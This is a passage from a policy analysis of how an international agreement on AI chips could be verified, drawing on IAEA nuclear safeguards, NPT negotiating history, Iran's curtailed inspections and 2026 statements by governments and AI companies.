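Chip teardown is the closest substitute for a swipe sample. Inspectors could collect reference chips from each declared fab, much as the IAEA took baseline samples at enrichment plants. If they then found a chip in a data centre that was in no register and matched no declared process, they would have strong evidence of an undeclared production line. They could test only the chips they found, however, so teardown would not expose the production line if the state kept its chips in a secret data centre that inspectors had not discovered.

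### How long could a fab stay secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert frontier fabs infeasible only for now. They argue that hidden data centres will become a problem sooner than covert fabs, because at any given threshold the fab would be bigger and easier to detect than the data centre.

The imaginary fab processes 10,000 wafers a month. If it draws 100 megawatts and power use scales in proportion to output, a line processing 25 wafers a month would draw a quarter of a megawatt. The real figure would be higher, since even a tiny line needs clean air and at least one of every essential machine, but it might still be well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect data centres. The line would yield about 800 good dies a month, or roughly one significant quantity under the strictest limit.

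A hidden fab keeps producing chips, which weakens the comparison with data centres. A hidden data centre of the same size contains a fixed number of chips, which age. Inspectors might therefore need to find smaller fabs than Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning suggests.

China's tool development also gives some reason for doubt. A secret government programme that had run for six years produced the Shenzhen EUV prototype, according to the Reuters investigation summarised in Slashdot's *How China Built Its 'Manhattan Project' To Rival the West*. The public learned of the machine months after its completion, from people who knew about the project rather than from satellites or power data. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known earlier and kept quiet.

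But one machine in a laboratory is much easier to hide than a fab, because it needs no steady supply of wafers and gases and ships no products. The case therefore does little to undermine the judgement that a covert frontier fab is infeasible today. It is stronger evidence that a state can build tools without telling anyone, which matters because domestic production was the figure in the scanner balance that outsiders could not check.

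Visits to toolmakers and research laboratories might be more useful than searches for hidden fabs. A tool factory has suppliers, specialist staff and test equipment, and inspectors who knew how many scanners it had finished could ask to see every one. They would need this access early, before a state had accumulated enough machines to equip a secret fab.

### Getting into a suspect site

Finding a suspicious building would not guarantee an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. They would let measured anomalies trigger some AI inspections automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

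Automatic triggers would work only if they were accurate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues have in mind anomalies in computing activity, but an unusual electricity bill at a warehouse is a much weaker signal than a prohibited training run. If most visits found only cold stores and aluminium workshops, governments would soon demand a higher threshold. An agreement could reserve automatic visits for when two independent kinds of evidence supported the same suspicion, such as a gap in the scanner balance and unexplained purchases of wafers.

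Inspectors would also depend heavily on tips, as the IAEA does. Baker found no state where the agency began investigating an undeclared nuclear facility mainly because of its ordinary procedures. A chip inspectorate would be even less likely to succeed without tips, because it would have no swipe samples.

The parties could at least agree not to obstruct each other's satellites. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, ten clauses protect such intelligence gathering and seven prohibit concealment. All of these clauses are in treaties between two states, so a chip agreement among more states would have no precedent in the database for including one.

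Baker tentatively considers the hypothetical system as a whole highly reliable because a violator would have to get past at least five layers of checks. Baker expects some of these layers to catch a violation at least nine times in ten. They include the instruments in fabs, the combined methods for finding undeclared machines and the sampling of chips, but not satellites and challenge inspections, which would do most of the detection when the fab itself is undeclared. The layers may also fail together, since a state that can silence its engineers can probably control its electricity records.

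The second premise, that a territorial duty would close the gap left by home-built tools, is therefore well supported for declared fabs and plausible for any secret fab large enough to supply a frontier AI industry. Nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to detect a small production line equipped with unreported home-built tools.

### Protecting recipes and customers' designs

Fab owners would have good reasons to resist inspection. A process recipe sets the temperatures, gases, times and exposures for hundreds of steps, and a rival who obtained it could save years of work. Manufacturers such as TSMC also hold the designs of many competing customers, and some fabs make chips for armed forces.

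Inspectors could do most of their work without seeing the process recipe. Managed access in a fab could work as it did at Brazil's Resende plant, where panels hid only the centrifuges. The operator would cover screens and keep visitors to an agreed route. Inspectors would read serial numbers, check the exposure counters and count wafer boxes. If a step was secret, they could count the wafers going in and coming out without observing the step itself.

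Customers' designs are harder to protect because inspectors have to know which wafers carry AI chips. They could measure the dies on a random wafer, but a large die might be a processor for ordinary servers. Somebody has to examine the circuit or test a finished chip to be sure. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors evaluate designs and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match them. The procedure is meant to check that chips contain agreed control mechanisms, but it could also show what kind of chip a fab was making.

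Software might reduce the exposure. For AI companies' code, Scher proposes automated reviews that report only what matters for compliance. A similar program could read a mask set's files inside the fab and report the die's size, its memory connections and whether it met the agreement's definition of an AI chip. Both sides would have to trust the program. Scher raises two difficulties that would also apply here. Inspectors must know that the review happens every time, and that the software does it competently and nobody can trick it.

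*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing. It studies tampering with chips, not secret production, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends reserving the most demanding checks for the chips where an attack would do most harm. An inspectorate could apply the same principle by closely examining production lines that can make AI chips and only counting the tools in fabs that make simple chips.

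Military production could defeat these compromises. If a state could keep inspectors away from any wafer it called military, it could make AI chips under an exemption much like the one for submarine fuel in comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors would at least need to count those wafers and measure their dies, even if they never saw the circuits.

Inspectors are a risk to a fab's trade secrets, because counting good and failed dies reveals its yield, which competitors would want to know. The IAEA manages similar information by restricting what it passes on, but few private employers compete for its inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. People who understand advanced fabs would also have attractive offers from industry,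 and would take what they had learned with them. An inspectorate would have to pay well and restrict where its former staff could work.

Nuclear inspectors have done their work without seeing most of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles. Baker thinks it is unclear whether AI verification can protect secrets equally well. On the available evidence, a fab could probably let inspectors count its tools and wafers without revealing its recipes. The third premise is less certain for customers' designs, because no one has shown that inspectors can reliably identify an AI chip while learning almost nothing else about it.

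### What inspections might cost

Baker also roughly estimated the direct cost of inspecting AI chips, mostly in data centres. The estimates suggest that it would be lower than the cost of the IAEA's nuclear safeguards or, if higher, less than ten times as much.

An inspectorate of the IAEA's size could visit every large data centre, and every modern fab run by TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, more than once a year. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres range from 100 to 1,000, and the four chipmakers each report fewer than 20 modern fabs.

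The number of items to inspect is less favourable. Suppose a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and the world has 2.5 billion suitable chips, a deliberately high estimate in 2023. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of finding the violation. By comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items.

The last comparison concerns lost production. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day, that a violation needs 10,000 chips for a year, and that AI chips produce all of the world's output. Inspections would then reduce that output by 0.006%, three times the figure for nuclear plants. Assuming that AI chips produce all output greatly exaggerates the loss, but assuming that a violation needs 10,000 chips for a year understates it if governments choose a strict limit. If 770 chips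 running for 30 days were enough for a violation, inspectors would have to sample every month and look for a much smaller group. The same formula then gives a loss of about 1%, some 160 times Baker's result.

For fabs, Baker assumes that inspectors can measure output without stopping production, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. At a large nuclear plant, for example, a full stocktaking can occupy ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and the plant usually has to shut down. A fab that stopped for two weeks a year would lose almost 4% of its output. Inspectors could read counters and serial numbers without stopping production, but could not open a scanner to check its optics. They could do that during maintenance, which the American Enterprise Institute says these machines need about every six months.

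## Why states accepted comprehensive safeguards, and whether chipmaking states would

Governments tolerate the cost and disruption of inspections if they get something they value in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave them such benefits for accepting inspections of their nuclear plants. The fourth premise, that the states that matter would accept a territorial duty, depends on whether a chip agreement could offer anything similar.

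### The treaty bargain

The NPT lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them, and Article III obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises wide exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate on nuclear disarmament.

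The bargain was unequal, and the weapon states have disarmed far less than many other states expected. But a government that gave up nuclear weapons also gained some assurance that its neighbours had done the same. West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb, could rely on American protection as well.

Even so, the industrial states bargained hard over inspection. By March 1971, a year after the treaty came into force, 63 states without nuclear weapons had ratified it and another 33 had signed but not ratified, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971). In *Safeguards* (1971), Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, explained that several signatories with large nuclear industries would not ratify until they had a satisfactory safeguards agreement. These states had a strong influence on the rules because, without them, the treaty would have missed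 many of the plants most worth inspecting.

### How negotiators met the objections

In April 1970 the IAEA's board set up a committee, open to all members, to draft the model agreement. Nearly 50 states took part, and they settled every difficult point without a vote over 82 meetings. *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970) called the task of applying comprehensive safeguards "quite different" from checking supplied items, but noted that some countries disagreed.

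Ungerer describes four groups. States that had ratified the treaty but had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result and would have accepted the existing rules. Industrial states wanted rules designed for the new treaty. Some of these were outside Euratom, the European nuclear community, and demanded the same treatment as its members. States that had not signed the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it.

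Industrial states worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets, and that competitors in the weapon states would escape the same burden. In a companion article to Ungerer's, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company argued that safeguards must not become international spying. He wanted inspectors to treat a plant as a set of blocks and measure what crossed the boundaries, leaving the work inside each block private. The model's material balance areas and strategic points follow this idea.

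The ceilings on inspectors' time came from the same worry. Myron Kratzer, an American official who took part in the talks, wrote that many delegations wanted firmer limits on the pattern and length of routine visits than the older rules provided. Imai suspected that the committee would have written the paragraphs on inspection frequency differently with more time. He also admitted that delegates had not always understood their agreement the same way, which may help explain why lawyers still argue about the agency's duty to look for undeclared material.

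Euratom posed a separate problem because it already had its own inspectors. Its members did not want two full sets of inspections, and other governments did not want a group of allies to inspect itself. The committee's solution was for every state, or Euratom on its members' behalf, to keep the accounts and for the IAEA to check them with its own measurements. Kratzer stressed that a finding of no diversion had to rest on independent evidence. The Euratom agreement came into force in 1977, the year after Japan ratified the treaty.

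The United States and Britain addressed the complaint about unfair competition by offering to open their civil plants to inspection. President Johnson made the American offer in December 1967, excluding only activities with direct national security significance. Ungerer thought the new rules had calmed most fears of discrimination, but that the rest would disappear only once the weapon states' civil material was adequately safeguarded too. The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. Since the agency inspects only the plants it selects, the offers probably mattered more as a gesture of equal treatment than as a check on either country.

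Finally, the committee agreed to pay for safeguards from the IAEA's regular budget while holding poorer members' contributions close to their 1971 level. Ungerer believed that if the talks had failed, some countries would have found it difficult or impossible to ratify the treaty. The states facing the most inspection thus helped write the rules, and some of the limits on inspectors were concessions made to win their consent.

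### Suppliers' conditions and the exception for India

Suppliers had a second way to widen safeguards. Article III.2 of the treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved. For years, most suppliers read this as requiring a customer outside the treaty to accept inspection only of the supplied items and the material used in them. Such a customer could buy a reactor while keeping inspectors out of its other plants, which a treaty member could not do.

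Suppliers closed this gap slowly. Canada began to require comprehensive safeguards for new sales in 1976, and an American law did the same in 1978. Other suppliers did not follow at once, which weakened the pressure to accept them. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors, France took over. West Germany adopted the condition in 1990, and Britain and France followed in 1991. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of the governments behind the 1978 export guidelines, made comprehensive safeguards a general condition of supply to states without nuclear weapons, but exempted existing contracts.

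By then, most countries that wanted to import reactors had already joined the treaty. The rule was most useful for stopping the remaining customers from playing suppliers off against each other. It probably had little to do with Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepting comprehensive safeguards, since all three had already signed agreements in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan continued to refuse, and each could already make its own weapons material.

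But by 2008 a shortage of uranium was forcing India to run its power reactors well below capacity. In September of that year, after a long American campaign, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 condition. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, but it kept its military plants closed to inspectors.

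Supporters argued that inspectors would gain access to more plants, and that three decades of restrictions had failed to bring India into the treaty. Critics objected that India was receiving trade benefits meant for states that had given up nuclear weapons, and that imported fuel for its civil reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs. The critics were right about the uranium. But by 2008 the suppliers probably could not have obtained comprehensive safeguards, because India valued its weapons more than imported fuel, and the United States wanted India as a partner.

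Supplier leverage therefore worked best early, when most countries still depended on foreign reactors and fuel. Foreign makers of chipmaking tools have a similar advantage over China, but it will shrink as Chinese toolmakers improve. To follow the NPT's approach, the foreign toolmakers' governments would offer China machines, parts and servicing in exchange for a nationwide declaration.

American policy has mostly aimed to deny China these goods instead. Testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. On that view, selling scanners to China in exchange for inspections would concede too much. It might be easier to defend a smaller trade, in which ASML would keep servicing the older scanners China already owns if China declared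 all its scanners, including home-built ones. China would get no new machines, but the servicing would help keep its fabs running, which supporters of a servicing ban want to prevent.

### Who would be inspected

The NPT could exempt five states from comprehensive safeguards because its inspections were meant to prevent new nuclear powers, not to count existing weapons. A chip agreement that similarly exempted the United States and China would leave out the two countries whose AI development it would most need to limit.

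An asymmetric agreement could still cover a lot of chip production. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have most of the world's advanced fabs, memory plants and scanner makers, and all depend on American support for their security, as West Germany and Japan did in 1970. Washington might persuade them to accept inspections that it refused at home. But ASML and TSMC already keep good records of what they make, so inspectors would learn least there. The agreement would also leave out China's home-built tools, which are the main reason for wanting a territorial duty.

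A symmetric agreement would place the same duties on the United States and China. Its closest precedents are the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which eventually let each side inspect the other. According to Baker, the first agreements relied on satellites and other national intelligence because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The two governments later accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and then of long-range ones.

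The same duties would also affect countries differently. A territorial declaration would cover most of the Chinese chip industry, but a large share of the AI chips that American companies use comes from Taiwan and South Korea. China would have good reason to insist on inspections there too. Inspections in Taiwan would be especially awkward because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The IAEA has managed a similar difficulty for decades by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under agreements that also involve the United States.

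China would also have reason to hesitate because declaring every domestically built scanner and its location would show American officials which of their export controls had worked and which Chinese firms to target next. The United States would have a similar but smaller problem at fabs that make chips for its armed forces.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes how fear of espionage can make agreement harder even as monitoring improves. He considers a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the deal use those doubts to demand more access. More access then increases the fear of espionage. Better AI tools speed up this cycle because they help inspectors detect cheating but also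 help them infer secrets from harmless-looking data.

His historical example is the failed 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

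Daley proposes joint technical trials before governments settle their positions, and a design that lets the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it. The measures also depend on both governments wanting warning of what the other is doing. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to give its rival that warning.

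Scanners are probably a better starting point than chip designs or training runs. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some weapons are easier to control than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, while equipment that could make biological weapons also makes beer and vaccines. A fab has some features of both. Its scanners are large and fixed, but only its output shows whether it is making phone processors or AI chips. A register of scanners would therefore expose fewer secrets than an account of everything a fab prints, but it would show only what the fab could make.

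### Starting with a limited system

Baker thinks states could overcome some of this resistance by starting with a limited system and expanding it later. The nuclear history partly supports this, since safeguards began with research reactors and small power reactors and eventually covered whole countries.

Progress was much slower once the wider duty became optional. Baker records that 132 states with comprehensive agreements had an Additional Protocol in force in 2021, 24 years after the IAEA's board approved the model. By mid-2025 the number had risen only to 138. That is about three-quarters of states with comprehensive agreements, an achievement for a voluntary measure. But Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, all with significant nuclear expertise, had still not accepted it in 2025. Brazil has linked any new duties to disarmament progress by the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt objects to taking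 on more duties while Israel remains outside the NPT.

According to Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*, negotiators kept the protocol voluntary to make sure the board would approve it, although some governments wanted it to be compulsory. A chip agreement might face the same choice. If governments could decline each expansion separately, the ones that worried others most might stop at the first stage. Drafters could avoid this by letting a technical body add new kinds of tool to the declaration without another treaty, but a cautious government might then refuse to join.

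The IAEA did find one useful incentive. As Mayhew explains, it later combined the two sets of inspection powers and relaxed some routine checks on less sensitive material in states where it had found no sign of undeclared activities. A chip inspectorate could similarly visit fabs less often in countries with a good record.

Mayhew also finds that most major improvements in safeguards followed a shock. Events in Iraq and North Korea convinced governments that the old system was inadequate, and frequent consultation then helped them agree on a new one. In 2005 the board created another committee to strengthen safeguards further, without a comparable crisis. The committee ended two years later without agreeing on recommendations.

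Waiting for a shock would be riskier with AI than with nuclear weapons. Iraq's programme was still unfinished when inspectors uncovered it, whereas a government caught after a secret training run might already have copied and hidden the model. This strengthens Baker's argument for creating broad powers early, but it does not make governments more likely to grant them.

### Iran since 2021

Even a state that has accepted inspections can later withdraw much of the access it granted. In February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Its comprehensive agreement remained in force, so inspectors could still check its declared uranium, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges it was making. A chip inspectorate in the same position could still visit the fabs but could no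 longer monitor the factories that build lithography scanners.

In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, and in September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. It also enriched uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

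The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void two months later, after United Nations sanctions returned and the board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. A second war began on 28 February 2026. By November 2026, Iran had still not said what had happened to the uranium, and the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

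The two sides explain the impasse differently. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Iran calls normal inspections under continued attack "materially impracticable", according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Iran's ambassador argues that holding Iran responsible blames the victim for the aggressor's acts, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

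Grossi has the stronger legal case, because comprehensive agreements contain no exemption for a state under attack. But the agency can only report a violation, not force a state to admit inspectors, so it has had to ask Iran for "incremental steps", a phrase from its November report quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran's complaint also matters for future agreements. Governments considering a chip declaration will have seen two states, one of them a leading member of the IAEA, bomb plants that inspectors had been visiting. The locations of big fabs are mostly public, so declaring them would help an attacker little. A list of factories that build scanners or make scarce parts would be much more useful to an attacker.

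### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil (2024) warns in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* against copying the IAEA without considering its limits. Governments created the agency after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Enforcement also depends on powerful states. The 2015 deal with Iran secured extensive inspections, but the United States badly weakened it by withdrawing and restoring sanctions.

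Wasil finds the same problem with chemical weapons. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights because it had violated the treaty, but Russia protected Syria from stronger action in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, Russia faced American sanctions but no official international investigation. This is discouraging for a chip agreement, because China and the United States both have a veto in the Security Council.

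Yet Wasil does not conclude that such an institution would be worthless. Inspectors can give governments facts they would not accept from a rival's intelligence service. An AI agreement also might not need to be permanent if it were meant to give researchers time to make advanced systems safe.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, likes the idea of an "IAEA for AI" but sees similar limits to it. He wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* while bombs were falling on Iran, and observed that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings but that this had not prevented the war. He also describes a "last mile" problem, which is that inspectors can measure enriched uranium much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. Similarly, AI inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but not the thousandth, or miss a company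 switching off an important safety feature. With AI, the time between a decision and a dangerous result could be very short.

Brundage answers critics of the comparison by arguing that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML. He also thinks most governments share an interest in preventing rogue AI and AI-assisted biological weapons, so they might agree on minimum standards and let inspectors check that everyone meets them.

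His point about suppliers is strong for today's most advanced chips but will weaken if Chinese scanners improve. His worry about short warning times applies less to fabs than to data centres, because a new scanner takes months to install and turning each wafer into working chips takes months more. The problem of enforcement is harder to answer, because if a chip inspectorate told Washington or Beijing that the other was cheating, both would most likely resume the race. The threat of a renewed race might deter cheating between rivals of similar strength, provided each preferred the agreement to an unrestricted race.

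Other supporters accept that the politics are not ready but want to prepare the technology now. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, points to American research on detecting nuclear tests and to later joint experiments with the Soviet Union. Technical preparation does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect, however. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not come into force.

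### What governments and AI companies have endorsed

The leading American AI companies now publicly ask for international rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. Two days earlier, OpenAI had called for an American-led coalition on AI safety, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026).

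These proposals mainly concern testing models and reporting accidents. They are compatible with a register of chipmaking tools but do not commit the companies to support one. The companies also have an interest in shared testing standards, which would bind their competitors, whereas fab inspections could delay the chips they all need.

The American government has rejected much weaker measures than fab inspections. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that fears of losing control of AI did not justify new structures of global governance (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

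China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony" and said that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology. He was criticising efforts to form exclusive groups rather than inspections, but he did not offer to open China's chip industry. Neither China nor the United States joined a call by leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries for binding safety measures. Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

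On this evidence, the fourth premise is false for now. The two governments whose consent matters most have shown no willingness to let foreign inspectors count their chipmaking tools. Their positions could change, as American and Soviet positions on missile inspections did, but an agreement that required territorial inspections from the first day could not start in 2026.

The two governments have nevertheless reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures as well as guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the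 pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Officials could use such talks to test ways of confirming a scanner's identity and location at a few fabs that both sides volunteered, before either government had to decide whether to declare its other fabs.
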